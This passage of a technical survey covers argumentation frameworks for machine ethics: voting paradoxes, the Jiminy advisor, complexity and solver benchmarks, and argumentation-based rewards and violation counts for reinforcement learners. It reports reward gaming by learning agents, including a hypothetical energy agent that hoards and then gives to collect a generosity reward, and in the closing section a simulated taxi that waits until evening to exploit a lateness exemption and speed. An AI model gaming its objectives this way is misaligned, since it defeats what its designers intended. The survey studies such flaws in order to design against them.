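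The paper also concedes that it links the strength of an argument only informally to Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection. One difficulty is that the scores are personal, whereas Scanlon excludes idiosyncratic preferences. The score might be 3 instead of 1 because the smoker is unusually secretive, but Scanlon's test would presumably depend on how much *anyone* in the smoker's position would mind. Using a typical score for each position would fit the theory better and leave less room for manipulation, but someone would have to decide which positions are similar.

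The framework also evaluates only one action at a time and gives its verdict in one step, so people cannot revise their reasons in response to one another. Its complexity has not been analysed.

### Voting on values or on verdicts

A group could avoid comparing strengths by voting on a single value order and then evaluating the framework once. Suppose the care robot can give the medication (beneficence), stay and discuss the refusal (autonomy), or go to another patient who is waiting (justice). Each option excludes the others, so the three arguments all attack one another. Three people vote:

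| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | autonomy | beneficence | justice |
| Nurse | beneficence | justice | autonomy |
| Ward manager | justice | autonomy | beneficence |

Each voter's ranking of the values gives a clear answer, but the majority preferences form a cycle. One majority ranks autonomy above beneficence, another ranks beneficence above justice, and a third ranks justice above autonomy. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785. The three arguments based on these values then defeat one another in a cycle, so grounded and preferred semantics accept none of them.

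The group could vote on the verdict instead, but this may contradict its votes on the underlying questions. Suppose three clinicians agree that the robot should give the medication if the patient lacks capacity or if beneficence outranks autonomy:

| Clinician | Does the patient have capacity? | Which value comes first? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | autonomy | give |
| 2 | yes | beneficence | give |
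| 3 | yes | autonomy | withhold |
| Majority | yes | autonomy | give |

The robot withholds the medication if it builds a graph from the majority's answers to the first two questions, but gives the medication if it follows the majority's verdict. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

The two procedures also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. When the group votes on the underlying questions, clinician 2 can get the desired verdict by falsely reporting that the patient lacks capacity. In a simple majority vote between giving and withholding, nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, but this guarantee doesn't extend to votes with more options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.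 Voting directly on whether to give or withhold also leaves the robot unable to explain the verdict with reasons that the group accepts.

Debate is an alternative to voting. Modgil and Bench-Capon's *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* describes how a ranking of values can emerge from debate, using Modgil's extended frameworks, in which arguments can challenge a ranking. The outcome then depends more on reasons than on the number of supporters. But if the nurse and the patient have equally good reasons for their rankings, the dilemma reappears as a dispute about the ranking.

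### Jiminy: ranking the stakeholders last

Jiminy is a design for a component that advises a machine on moral decisions. Its designers did not want it to decide by majority or always give one stakeholder priority over the others.

An early version, by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, uses the example of a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are five arguments:

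| Argument | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Parents: tell the parents and leave the police out of it | parents | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Law: call the police, because this is illegal for a minor | law | health, legality |
| Manufacturer: do not report customers to the police | manufacturer | good to consumers, privacy |
| Medical: if the use is medical, the rule that makes it illegal does not apply | child | none |
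| Sensor: the use is recreational | observation | none |

Sensor defeats Medical, which would otherwise undercut Law. Two preferred extensions remain, {Law, Sensor} and {Parents, Manufacturer, Sensor}. Liao and colleagues choose between them by comparing the values each promotes. They rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health.

The result depends on how the program compares sets of values. Under the democratic comparison, which ASPIC+ also offers, the extension with Law wins because legality outranks every value in the other extension, so the home calls the police. Under the program's elitist comparison, a set is at least as good as another if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other set. Both sets contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie.

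Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied this value order, so the stakeholders do not choose it. If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic comparison would leave the matter to the parents. Because the graph is coarse, rejecting Parents also removes the advice to tell the parents, although nobody objected to that advice.

The later version, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, has no overall ranking of values or stakeholders, because people may not agree on one. It represents each stakeholder by a set of norms, which can be obligations, permissions or classifications. A classification determines what something counts as, such as whether a remark counts as a threat. Classifications and permissions take priority over obligations. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict. If they do, it has three ways to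 resolve the conflict, and it can stop as soon as no conflicting obligations remain:

1. Put all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph, so that they can attack and defend one another.
2. Combine the stakeholders' norms, so that a single argument can use norms from several of them.
3. Use context-dependent rules to rank the stakeholders.

In the example for this version, a smart speaker has overheard evidence of a serious threat to society. The user has norms in favour of protecting privacy and reporting threats, but the first defeats the second. The law requires the speaker to comply with the law, and companies that do business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a threat. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, and one of its norms is that this counts as doing business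 there.

| Stage | Possible sets of obligations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | obey the law; protect privacy; collect data |
| Arguments together | collect data and report the threat; protect privacy |
| Norms combined | obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR; collect data and report the threat; protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
| Stakeholders ranked | obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR |

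Combining the arguments revives the user's norm about reporting, because collecting data defeats privacy, which had defeated reporting. Combining the norms then produces an argument that no stakeholder had alone. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the law's norm requires such companies to follow the GDPR. This adds a third option and worsens the conflict. In a variant that Liao and colleagues also describe, the law permits the speaker not to protect privacy, and the second step leaves only one extension.

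The ranking rules put the law above the manufacturer if the speaker collects data, and above the user if it has found a threat. Without a threat, the user would rank above the law. The first two rules apply, so the law's argument defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. The speaker then reports the threat, which is the user's own norm.

Combining the norms could let the care robot give medication that the patient refuses, without anyone ranking the hospital above the patient. Suppose a hospital norm classifies anyone who fails an assessment as lacking capacity, and the law permits the robot to override a refusal by someone who lacks capacity. Together these norms can defeat the patient's refusal, though neither can alone. But the hospital gains a good deal of influence by writing the classification, because the patient's obligations cannot defeat it. Liao and colleagues'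 main safeguard against biased norms is to make them public so that other stakeholders can scrutinise them.

Jiminy is also designed to stop stakeholders from giving themselves priority. Suppose a rule ranks the hospital above the patient in an emergency, and the hospital classifies a missed dose as an emergency. If the patient's classification defeats the hospital's, the hospital could use its new priority to protect the claim that gave it priority. Jiminy prevents this by requiring the hospital's classification to survive before any ranking applies. The protection is incomplete because, if the two classifications defeat each other, preferred semantics still accepts the hospital's classification in one of two extensions.

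Jiminy never compares how strongly people feel, so it needs no common scale. Instead, its ranking rules determine whose norms take precedence in a given situation, so whoever writes the rules decides the hardest cases. Liao and colleagues assume that the rules are given. For sensitive applications, they suggest that stakeholders might agree to accept a recommendation from the earliest stage that resolves the conflict, so that Jiminy favours some stakeholders over others only when necessary.

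In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues explain why designers do not settle these conflicts in advance, even though they have to anticipate the sensitive situations. A machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime, and keeping their norms separate makes it possible to add or remove a stakeholder and to trace who supported a decision. Alcaraz, whose own system adapts Jiminy, also values this modularity.

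Conflicts may remain even after Jiminy has ranked the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues suggest several options, one of which is to let the machine choose its actions without constraint. A care robot without moral reasoning of its own would then follow its ordinary program, which may be to deliver the medication.

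## What it costs to evaluate each kind of framework

Evaluating a graph once for each patient, nurse and relative multiplies the work, but the running time usually depends much more on the question asked about the graph than on the number of people. A program can find the grounded extension of a very large graph quickly, yet it may run out of time trying to show that an argument belongs to every preferred extension of a much smaller one.

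### Complexity results

The table gives worst-case results. *ICCMA 2023* (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen), a report on a competition between argumentation programs, lists the results for Dung's framework and for "flat" assumption-based argumentation (ABA), in which no rule has an assumption as its conclusion. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2005) lists those for value-based frameworks. Dunne and colleagues proved the results for budgets, and Bistarelli and Santini restate them. *Solving Advanced Argumentation Problems with Answer Set Programming* (Brewka, Diller and colleagues, 2019) lists the results for abstract dialectical frameworks, in which the designer writes a separate acceptance rule for each argument. The entries for ABA+, ASPIC+ and graded semantics follow from the definitions.

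| Framework | Question about an argument | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dung | Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Dung | Is it in some preferred (or some stable) extension? | NP-complete |
| Dung | Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Dung | Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Value-based | Does an audience with a complete value order accept it? | linear time |
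| Value-based | Is it subjectively acceptable? | NP-complete |
| Value-based | Is it objectively acceptable? | coNP-complete |
| Budget | Is it in some grounded extension within the budget? | NP-complete |
| Budget | Is it in every grounded extension within the budget? | coNP-complete |
| Flat ABA | The four questions for Dung's framework | the same as for Dung |
| ABA+, ASPIC+ | Is it in some preferred (or some stable) extension? | at least as hard as for Dung |
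| Abstract dialectical | Does the grounded interpretation accept it? | coNP |
| Abstract dialectical | Does every preferred interpretation accept it? | Π₃ᴾ |
| Graded, no cycles | What is its strength? | linear time |

Linear time means the work grows in proportion to the number of arguments and links. Π₂ᴾ and Π₃ᴾ are complexity classes at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP and coNP. Most specialists believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below it.

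Čyras and Toni designed ABA+ to reduce to ordinary ABA when there are no preferences, so evaluating it cannot be easier in general than evaluating ABA. ASPIC+ can reproduce any Dung graph. The designer writes one premise and one defeasible rule for each argument, and for each attack adds a rule concluding that the target's rule does not apply. A fast general method for ASPIC+ would therefore also solve the NP-complete problems in Dung's framework.

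A graded semantics needs only one pass over a graph without cycles, so it runs in linear time. With cycles, the running time depends on how many rounds the scores take to converge, and they may not converge.

Acceptance rules make even grounded semantics slow to compute. If some of the arguments that a rule mentions are undecided, the program can accept the argument the rule governs only if the rule is true for every combination of accepting and rejecting the undecided ones. With 20 undecided arguments, the program has to check about a million combinations in the worst case.

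### Choosing among extensions

A program can show that G, the argument for giving the medication, belongs to some preferred extension by finding just one admissible set that contains G, because every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. Finding this set takes much more computation than checking that it is admissible.

Showing that G does *not* belong to every preferred extension is harder. One preferred extension without G is enough, but to confirm that a candidate is preferred, the program has to rule out every larger admissible set that contains it, which is a coNP-complete problem. For the 2025 competition, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner) also accepts an admissible set that attacks G as evidence, because any preferred extension that includes this set must leave G out. Such a set does not always exist.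 For example, if the graph contains only G and an argument that attacks both G and itself, with no other attacks, the only admissible set is the empty set.

Stable extensions are easier to check than preferred ones because the program does not have to rule out larger sets. In a graph without odd cycles, every preferred extension is stable, and Bench-Capon and colleagues note that deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is then only coNP-complete. A designer who removes odd cycles to avoid strange verdicts therefore also saves time. If the graph has no cycles, the program does not need to search.

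### Searching value orders

A complete value order also removes the need to search, provided that no cycle of attacks lies within a single value, because the audience then has exactly one preferred extension. If nobody has fixed the order, there are 120 possible orders to check for five values and 3,628,800 for ten. At one millisecond per evaluation, checking them all takes about an eighth of a second for five values and an hour for ten.

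Bench-Capon and colleagues show that a general shortcut is unlikely. They turn any 3-SAT formula into a graph with a target argument that is subjectively acceptable exactly when some assignment makes the formula true:

1. For each variable in the formula, four arguments attack one another in a ring. They alternate between two values, which belong to that variable alone and stand for "true" and "false". If the audience ranks "true" higher, the first and third arguments survive. If it ranks "false" higher, the second and fourth survive.
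2. Each clause of the formula, meaning each condition that has to hold, becomes an argument that attacks the target.
3. An argument in a variable's ring attacks a clause's argument if that setting of the variable satisfies the clause.
4. The target survives only if something defeats every clause's argument, so a ranking that saves the target also gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

(The clauses and the target share one further value, which the audience can rank last.)

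This construction needs two values for every variable, so it produces hard cases only when there are many values. A hospital that uses beneficence, autonomy, non-maleficence and justice has 24 possible orders, so 24 quick evaluations can establish whether an argument is objectively acceptable. Longer lists of values are more of a concern but may still be manageable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that Dunne later identified a large class of frameworks for which both kinds of acceptability can be decided in polynomial time. Whether a framework belongs to this class depends on which values conflict with each other.

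Finding a ranking of values that makes a given set of arguments exactly the preferred extension is easier, though it seems to require more. Bench-Capon and colleagues' algorithm finds such a ranking, or reports that none exists, in time proportional to the square of the number of arguments. Knowing the whole set removes most of the guesswork, because the audience must rank the target's value higher whenever one member attacks another, and some member must defeat every argument outside the set.

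### Choosing which attacks to ignore

Grounded semantics takes little computation in Dung's framework because there is only one grounded extension. With an inconsistency budget, each permitted choice of attacks to ignore gives its own grounded extension, and a framework with 20 attacks can have more than a million such choices.

It is also coNP-complete to check whether a given budget is the smallest that makes a particular set a grounded extension. Bistarelli and Santini explain that there may be several groups of attacks a program could ignore to get the set accepted, each with a different total weight. For an admissible set, by contrast, the program can identify exactly which attacks it must ignore and add up their weights, so budgets make admissible and stable semantics no harder to evaluate.

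Coste-Marquis and colleagues' policy of using the smallest budget that gives a non-empty grounded extension also takes little computation, at least when weights are combined by addition. A grounded extension is non-empty only if some argument has no attackers, so the program can add up the weights of the attacks on each argument and use the lowest total as the budget.

### Building arguments from rules

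In a structured framework, the program may have to build the graph before evaluating it. Suppose the robot may give a drug only after ten safety checks, and it can confirm each check from the patient's record or by asking a nurse. The designer writes 20 rules for the checks and one that combines them. Each argument for giving the drug uses one source per check, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such arguments. With 20 checks, 41 rules produce more than a million. A doubt about a single entry in the record attacks half of them.

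The program can avoid the explosion by reasoning on the rules directly. It starts with the premises, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until it derives nothing new. In the example this takes two rounds, one for the checks and one for the conclusion. ABA suits this method because its semantics is defined on sets of assumptions, so a program can test whether one set attacks another without listing all the ways of deriving the attack. *ASPforABA*, a program by Lehtonen, Järvisalo and Wallner, does this with answer set programming, in which the user describes a solution in logical rules and a general solver searches for it. *Harnessing Incremental Answer Set Solving for Reasoning in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2021) extends the technique to ABA problems above NP.

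Building the arguments can still be worthwhile. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) covers the version of ABA where some assumptions follow from others. (In Čyras and Toni's example, Dan says one should always trust Bob, so anyone who assumes Dan is trustworthy must trust Bob too.) This version is harder than flat ABA, and the number of arguments can grow exponentially. But once redundant arguments were removed, the program that built arguments could outperform the one that worked on the rules, particularly on problems at the second level of the hierarchy. The paper also identifies two restricted forms, atomic and additive, that are no harder to evaluate than flat ABA.

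The amount of computation also depends on the choice of logic. When arguments come from classical logic, a designer typically requires each one to have consistent premises that imply the conclusion, with no unnecessary premises. *Utilizing ASP for Generating and Visualizing Argumentation Frameworks* (2013) notes that constructing even one such argument is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Simple rules like those for the care robot avoid this computation.

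### What solvers manage in practice

Worst-case complexity can be misleading, since real graphs may be much easier to evaluate. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has tested programs every two years since 2015. It dropped grounded semantics in 2021, and the remaining tasks are nearly all at least as hard as NP or coNP.

Most of the exact programs translate the graph into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment that makes the formula true. To compute a preferred extension, a program can use the solver to find a complete extension, then a larger one that contains it, and so on until the solver proves that no larger one exists.

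The 2025 competition used 322 graphs and 320 ABA frameworks, with a limit of 1,200 seconds for each. A program's score is its average time in seconds, counting 2,400 for anything it failed to finish. Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, announced the final results in February 2026. These are the best scores on five of the tasks, from ICCMA's *Results and Data*:

| Input | Is the argument or claim accepted in … | Best program | Score | Unfinished |
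|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | some preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88 | at most 11 of 322 |
| Graph | some stable extension? | Fudge | 73 | at most 9 of 322 |
| Graph | every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127 | at most 17 of 322 |
| ABA | some preferred extension? | ASPforABA | 294 | at most 39 of 320 |
| ABA | every preferred extension? | ASPforABA | 344 | at most 45 of 320 |

The last column follows from the scores. In the first row, for example, 12 unfinished graphs alone would have pushed the average above 89. The scores are not typical running times, because each unfinished graph counts as 2,400 seconds. In a separate track with a 60-second limit, a program called Scallop answered the first question correctly for 304 of the 322 graphs.

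These graphs are far larger than any a hospital ethicist would draw by hand. The organisers excluded graphs with fewer than 100 arguments. In 2023, when the selection was similar, the largest graph had 2.5 million arguments and the average was about 30,000. For 314 of the 329 graphs that year, at least one program could decide whether the queried argument belonged to some preferred extension. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Järvisalo and colleagues report that, on the hardest tasks, every program failed on some graphs with only 301 to 1,489 arguments, several of them randomly generated.

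The ABA scores are worse partly because the organisers chose difficult material. Of the 320 frameworks, 80 came from the previous competition's random generator and 120 from a generator designed to produce hard cases. The other 120 resemble ASPIC+ theories from an application at the Dutch National Police, as the organisers explain in *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications (Arg&App 2025)* (Cocarascu, Doutre and colleagues, eds., 2025). Apostolakis and colleagues describe these as computationally simple for the competition's tasks. This is encouraging for people who write rules for practical use, although one application is a small sample.

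The track's results are also some evidence on whether to build a graph. AcbAr translates each ABA framework into a Dung graph of polynomial size and passes it to mu-toksia. On the first ABA task it scored 819, against 294 for ASPforABA, which works directly on the rules. The programs differ in other ways too, so the translation may not explain the whole gap.

### Updating the last answer

When a clinician adds one argument, most of the graph stays the same, so the program may not need to start again. In a graph without cycles, the change can affect only the arguments reached by following the arrows from the new one.

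Reusing earlier work is less certain to save time when the graph has cycles. The 2023 competition tested this with graphs that changed repeatedly. Each test had 64 rounds, and in each round a program answered 16 questions and the organisers made 32 random additions and deletions. Crustabri, which keeps its formula and switches parts of it on and off, came first on all three tasks. But mu-toksia entered in two versions, and the one that reused its formula in this way did worse than the one that started afresh each time. On the question about preferred extensions, they scored 794 and 622. Another program, κ-solutions, stored up to three earlier extensions in case they were still valid after a change, and it came last on every task. Reusing work evidently has drawbacks, so a designer should measure both methods before choosing.

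### Accepting some wrong answers

If exact evaluation takes too long, a program can estimate the answer, for example by solving an easier problem. Järvisalo and colleagues describe harper++, which computes only the grounded extension. It classifies an argument as belonging to every preferred extension if the argument is in the grounded extension, and to at least one preferred extension if the grounded extension does not attack it. In 2025 this was right for 304 of the 322 graphs on the first question but only 225 on the second. The result on the first question may partly reflect an uneven mix of "yes" and "no" answers, which the 2023 report noted for that task.

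A neural network can also learn to predict from the graph's structure whether an argument is accepted. Training takes time, but each prediction afterwards is fast. FastAFGCN, which combines a network with information from the grounded extension, was correct on the same two questions for 298 and 226 graphs. When the question was whether an argument belongs to every stable extension, it was correct for only 168, little better than guessing.

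A network can have high accuracy and still make serious errors. In Cocarascu and colleagues' volume, Preesha Gehlot and colleagues describe an early experiment by Isabelle Kuhlmann and Matthias Thimm, whose network reached about 80% accuracy but had an F1 score below 0.4. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of acceptable arguments that the network accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. If few arguments in a graph are acceptable, a network can be highly accurate while rejecting almost every argument, including the finding that should have changed the robot's decision.

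Gehlot and colleagues built the first such network for ABA. It represents claims and rules as nodes and learns separately from support, derivation and attack links. They trained it on the 2023 competition's frameworks and 19,500 artificial ones to predict which assumptions belong to some stable extension. Its F1 score was 0.65 overall and up to 0.71 on small frameworks. They then used the predictions to assemble whole extensions, with an F1 score above 0.85 on small frameworks and about 0.58 on those with 1,000 atomic statements. On the largest frameworks, with 4,000 or 5,000 statements, the method ran 2.3 times as fast as a leading exact solver. That speedup is modest given how many mistakes the method makes, and its predictions are best on small frameworks, which exact solvers already handle easily.

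For a care robot, it also matters whether a program's errors are wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected arguments. The program fargo-limited searches to a limited depth for an admissible set that contains the argument. It answers "yes" only if it finds one, so every "yes" is correct, but a "no" may be wrong because the search stopped too soon. In 2025 it correctly decided whether an argument belonged to some preferred extension for 282 of the 322 graphs. A robot could act on a "yes" and call a nurse after a "no", so the errors would take up staff time but would not lead the robot to act on an argument that it should have rejected. Neither the grounded shortcut for that question nor a neural network guarantees that a "yes" is correct.

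### A million evaluations

A reinforcement learner that consults a judge (an argumentation component that assesses its actions) at every step may need a million evaluations in one training run. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, they add about 17 minutes to the run. If the judge has to check all 120 possible rankings of five values at a millisecond each, the evaluations add about 33 hours. With ten values, they would add about 115 years.

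Many of these evaluations would be repeats. If G, R and C can each be present or absent, and the attacks between them never change, there are eight graphs, and the program can work out all eight verdicts before training starts. Twenty such arguments give about a million graphs, though a training run would probably produce only a fraction of them. Storing verdicts works less well when the graph contains numbers that change from step to step, such as an estimate of the patient's reluctance, because the same combination may never occur twice. With a graded semantics on a graph without cycles, the program can simply recalculate the strengths each time, but with a weighted framework that has a budget, it may have to repeat its search.

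## Using argumentation to steer a reinforcement learner

A designer who can evaluate arguments at every training step still has to decide how the verdicts should affect the learner. The verdicts can change the learner's reward, count toward a separate tally of violations that the learner minimizes before it considers reward, or remove forbidden actions from the learner's options.

The difference is clearest when the reward for the task is large. With the rewards in the earlier example, the care robot learned to override every refusal. If overriding counts as a violation, or a filter removes that option, the robot respects refusals no matter how large the reward for giving the dose is.

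### Turning arguments into a reward

Changing the reward is the most common approach. Vishwanath and colleagues list 22 papers that do it, against eight that modify the policy. In *AJAR* (2023), a conference paper about distributing energy in a smart grid, the reward comes from a set of judges, one for each moral value. Chaput explains the procedure in a thesis chapter, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*:

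1. For each value, the designer draws a graph of every argument that might become relevant. Each argument is a pro (the action served the value), a con (it harmed the value) or neutral, and has a condition that determines when it is active.
2. After each action, the judge deletes the arguments whose conditions do not hold.
3. It computes the grounded extension of what remains.
4. It counts the pros and cons in that extension and returns pros / (pros + cons), or 1/2 if there are none.
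5. An aggregation function, such as the average, combines the judges' scores into one reward.

Suppose the care robot's beneficence judge has one pro, that the patient took the drug, and one con, that the patient went untreated. The autonomy judge has a pro for honouring a refusal and a con for overriding one. The finding of incapacity is neutral and attacks both.

| Situation | Action | Beneficence | Autonomy | Average |
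|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses | give | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patient refuses | withhold | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patient refuses but lacks capacity | give | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Patient refuses but lacks capacity | withhold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The finding of incapacity decides the case, as it did in Dung's framework. Without it, the result is a tie and the dilemma returns. But the conflict between beneficence and autonomy no longer appears in any graph, because each value has its own graph and an argument about one cannot attack an argument about the other. Chaput separated the values so that a designer can add or remove one without working out how its arguments interact with the others. The drawback is that the aggregation function has to resolve every conflict between values.

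Within a single value, attacks can help correct a learner that exploits its reward. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy at one step and gives it away at the next to be rewarded for generosity. The designer can add the argument "the agent hoarded energy at the previous step" to attack the argument in favour of the gift. The list of active arguments also helps the designer find the problem. A reward that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 looks odd, and the designer can see why it alternates when "stored too much" is followed by "gave a lot" in the list.

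### The smart-grid experiments

Chaput tested the judges in a simulated neighbourhood where each building was a learning agent. The small version had 20 households, five offices and a school, and the medium version had 80 households, 20 offices and a school. At every step, each agent chose six quantities, such as how much energy to consume, store or buy. Four judges assessed the results, one each for meeting the building's own needs, affordability, equal comfort across buildings, and avoiding trade with the national grid.

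Chaput tried five ways of turning pros and cons into a score, three aggregation functions and two learning algorithms, with ten runs for each scenario. Some runs started with only the affordability judge and added the others at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. Other runs removed judges at the same steps. The average reward was above 0.9 in every condition.

This shows that the agents could learn from the judges' rewards, even when the set of values changed partway through. It is weaker evidence that they behaved well, because the measure of success was the same reward that trained them. Some scoring functions also produce high scores more easily than others. One of the three with slightly higher results returns the smaller of 1 and (1 + pros) / (1 + cons), so an action with two pros and two cons gets the maximum score. Chaput presents the work as a proof of concept, with untuned settings and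 no comparison with other learning algorithms. Weak comparisons are common in this field. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally tested ethical learners against baselines that did not represent ethics.

### What counting and averaging lose

Counting arguments ignores how serious each one is. "The patient went untreated" counts as one con whether the missed drug is a vitamin or insulin. The basic formula also returns 1 for both three pros and four pros when there are no cons, so the learner has no incentive to add the fourth.

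It can even let a courtesy offset a wrong. Suppose the designer gives the autonomy judge another pro, that the robot explained the benefits first. If the robot explains and then overrides the refusal, that judge has one pro and one con and returns 0.5, so the average over both moral values is 0.75. If the robot explains and then accepts the refusal, the average is 0.5. The new argument was meant to encourage respect, but it breaks the tie in favour of overriding the patient.

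Chaput's other scoring functions solve some of these problems. One starts at 0.5, adds a fixed amount for each pro and subtracts a fixed amount for each con. These amounts depend on how many pros and cons the whole graph contains. A fourth pro then adds as much as the first, but if two pros can never both hold, the top score can't be reached. Another function divides by the largest number of arguments that have been active together so far, so the same behaviour can score lower after that maximum rises.

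Averaging the judges' scores brings back numerical trade-offs between values, which argumentation might seem to avoid. An agent that scores 1 on three values and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75, which beats an agent that scores 0.7 on all four. How much a gain on one value offsets a loss on another depends on how many arguments the designer happened to write for each. In Alcaraz's account of AJAR, the same aggregation includes the reward for the ordinary task, so the agent can also trade ethics against the task.

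Taking the lowest score instead of the average forces the agent to attend to its worst value, but Chaput noticed that this can leave learning stuck. If a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2 for one value, the reward can't exceed 0.2 however much the other scores improve. To fix this, Chaput picks one judge's score at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest has a 75% chance of being picked.

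The remedy has a flaw in the case it was meant for. If one of two judges is stuck at a score of 0.2 and the other gives 0.5, the reward averages about 0.32. But if the other gives 1, the program never selects that judge, and the reward falls to 0.2. The average reward peaks when the second judge gives about 0.67, so the agent has a reason not to raise that score further.

Alcaraz, who helped develop AJAR, now considers its aggregation method largely arbitrary. Alcaraz accepts balancing a moral value against the task in some ethical decisions, but not when a norm imposes an obligation.

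### Counting violations separately

Emery Neufeld's norm-guided learner keeps obligations out of the reward. As Alcaraz describes it, labels on each state record the relevant facts, and a set of norms determines from the labels whether the agent has committed a violation. As in Jiminy, some norms are classifications. In an example based on Dutch rules for holiday cottages, one norm classifies a red fence as not white, and another requires any fence to be white. A state with the labels "fence" and "red fence" is therefore a violation.

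The agent learns two numbers for each action in each state. Q_R is the ordinary Q-value. Q_V is the number of violations it can expect, written as a negative number. To choose an action, the agent

1. keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V, and
2. picks the one with the highest Q_R among them.

This choice is lexicographic, like the layers of values in the section on graded strength. The agent compares actions by their violations first and uses reward only to break ties. Q_V includes future violations, so the agent can accept one violation now if every alternative leads to two later. Alcaraz advises against discounting future violations when the task has a definite end, because discounting would give too little weight to a distant but inevitable violation.

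Alcaraz argues against subtracting a penalty from the reward because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and treat two violations like one. In a finite task with bounded rewards, a large enough penalty would lead to the same choices as the lexicographic rule. But the designer would have to know how large the penalty must be, and might have to recalculate it whenever the task's rewards changed.

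Neufeld's version takes the norms and their conditions as given. Alcaraz's own design, π-NoCCHIO, uses argumentation to decide whether a norm applies. It adapts Jiminy's models of stakeholders, but assesses the outcome of an action instead of recommending one in advance. Each norm has a separate graph, in which the norm itself is an argument and exceptions attack it:

1. The program extracts facts from the state that the agent has reached.
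2. Each stakeholder's model turns these facts into arguments that bear on the norm.
3. The program merges the arguments and attacks into one graph and computes the grounded extension.
4. If the norm is undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders removes one side of each mutual attack where it can. If the norm is still undecided, the program treats it as not in force.
5. If the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of –1.

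Suppose an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city street where a norm forbids stopping. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are exempt, and law enforcement's model contains the counterargument that there is a parking area nearby. The counterargument defeats the exemption and reinstates the norm, so stopping was a violation.

After training, the taxi might expect the following from its options, in Alcaraz's figures:

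| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The learner drives at 50 km/h, the more rewarding of the two lawful options. By this stage it no longer needs the stakeholders' models, because their verdicts are built into the learned numbers. The designer can remove the models before deployment, which protects the stakeholders' private information, and an investigator can reconnect them after an accident.

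The rule for undecided norms needs care in a hospital. Suppose the norm is "do not medicate a patient who refuses", with an exception for patients who lack capacity. If the hospital argues that the patient lacks capacity and relatives argue the opposite, the two arguments attack each other and the norm is undecided. Ranking the hospital first would settle a question of fact by who is speaking. Without a ranking, the program treats the norm as not in force, so doubt about the patient's capacity is enough to let the robot override the refusal and give the drug without a violation. A more cautious designer would keep a norm in force until somebody establishes an exception.

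### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested the design in a world of 100 squares, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building within 60 steps. Three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger was waiting on the road and another at a parking spot. The taxi earned 100 points for a delivery and lost 1 point for each slow step, half a point for each fast step and 5 points for collecting the passenger at the parking spot. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes.

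In the first version, the trained taxi committed no violations and scored 77, when the best possible score without violations was 79. In the second, waiting for a passenger carried no penalty and a pick-up earned a bonus. The taxi reached the best possible score without violations, 140.5. Its learning curve shows that the two goals conflicted for a while. The taxi first discovered the bonus for the passenger on the road, then learned to leave that passenger alone, and its reward fell until it found the one at the parking spot. In a third version, the speeding norm sometimes applied at random even when the conditions for an exception held, to imitate a human operator stepping in, and the taxi learned to comply with that too.

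A fourth version used the relaxed form of layered choice, which here kept every action whose expected violations were within a fixed margin of the lowest. The margin prevents a small error in an estimate that is still changing from ruling out an action. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a small piece of pavement and earned more than a taxi with no margin, which stayed on the road.

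However, the margin applies anew at each decision, and Q_V covers only future violations, so the margin does not limit total violations. A taxi that has just crossed one piece of pavement can cross the next under the same margin.

These results show that the method works in a small world with a few hand-written norms. Both taxis used π-NoCCHIO, so the experiments do not show whether it does better than a well-chosen penalty.

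### Agents that switch norms off

The taxi got a perfect score in the second version, but it exploited an exception to the speed limit. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the limit, so the taxi waited for the evening and then drove fast.

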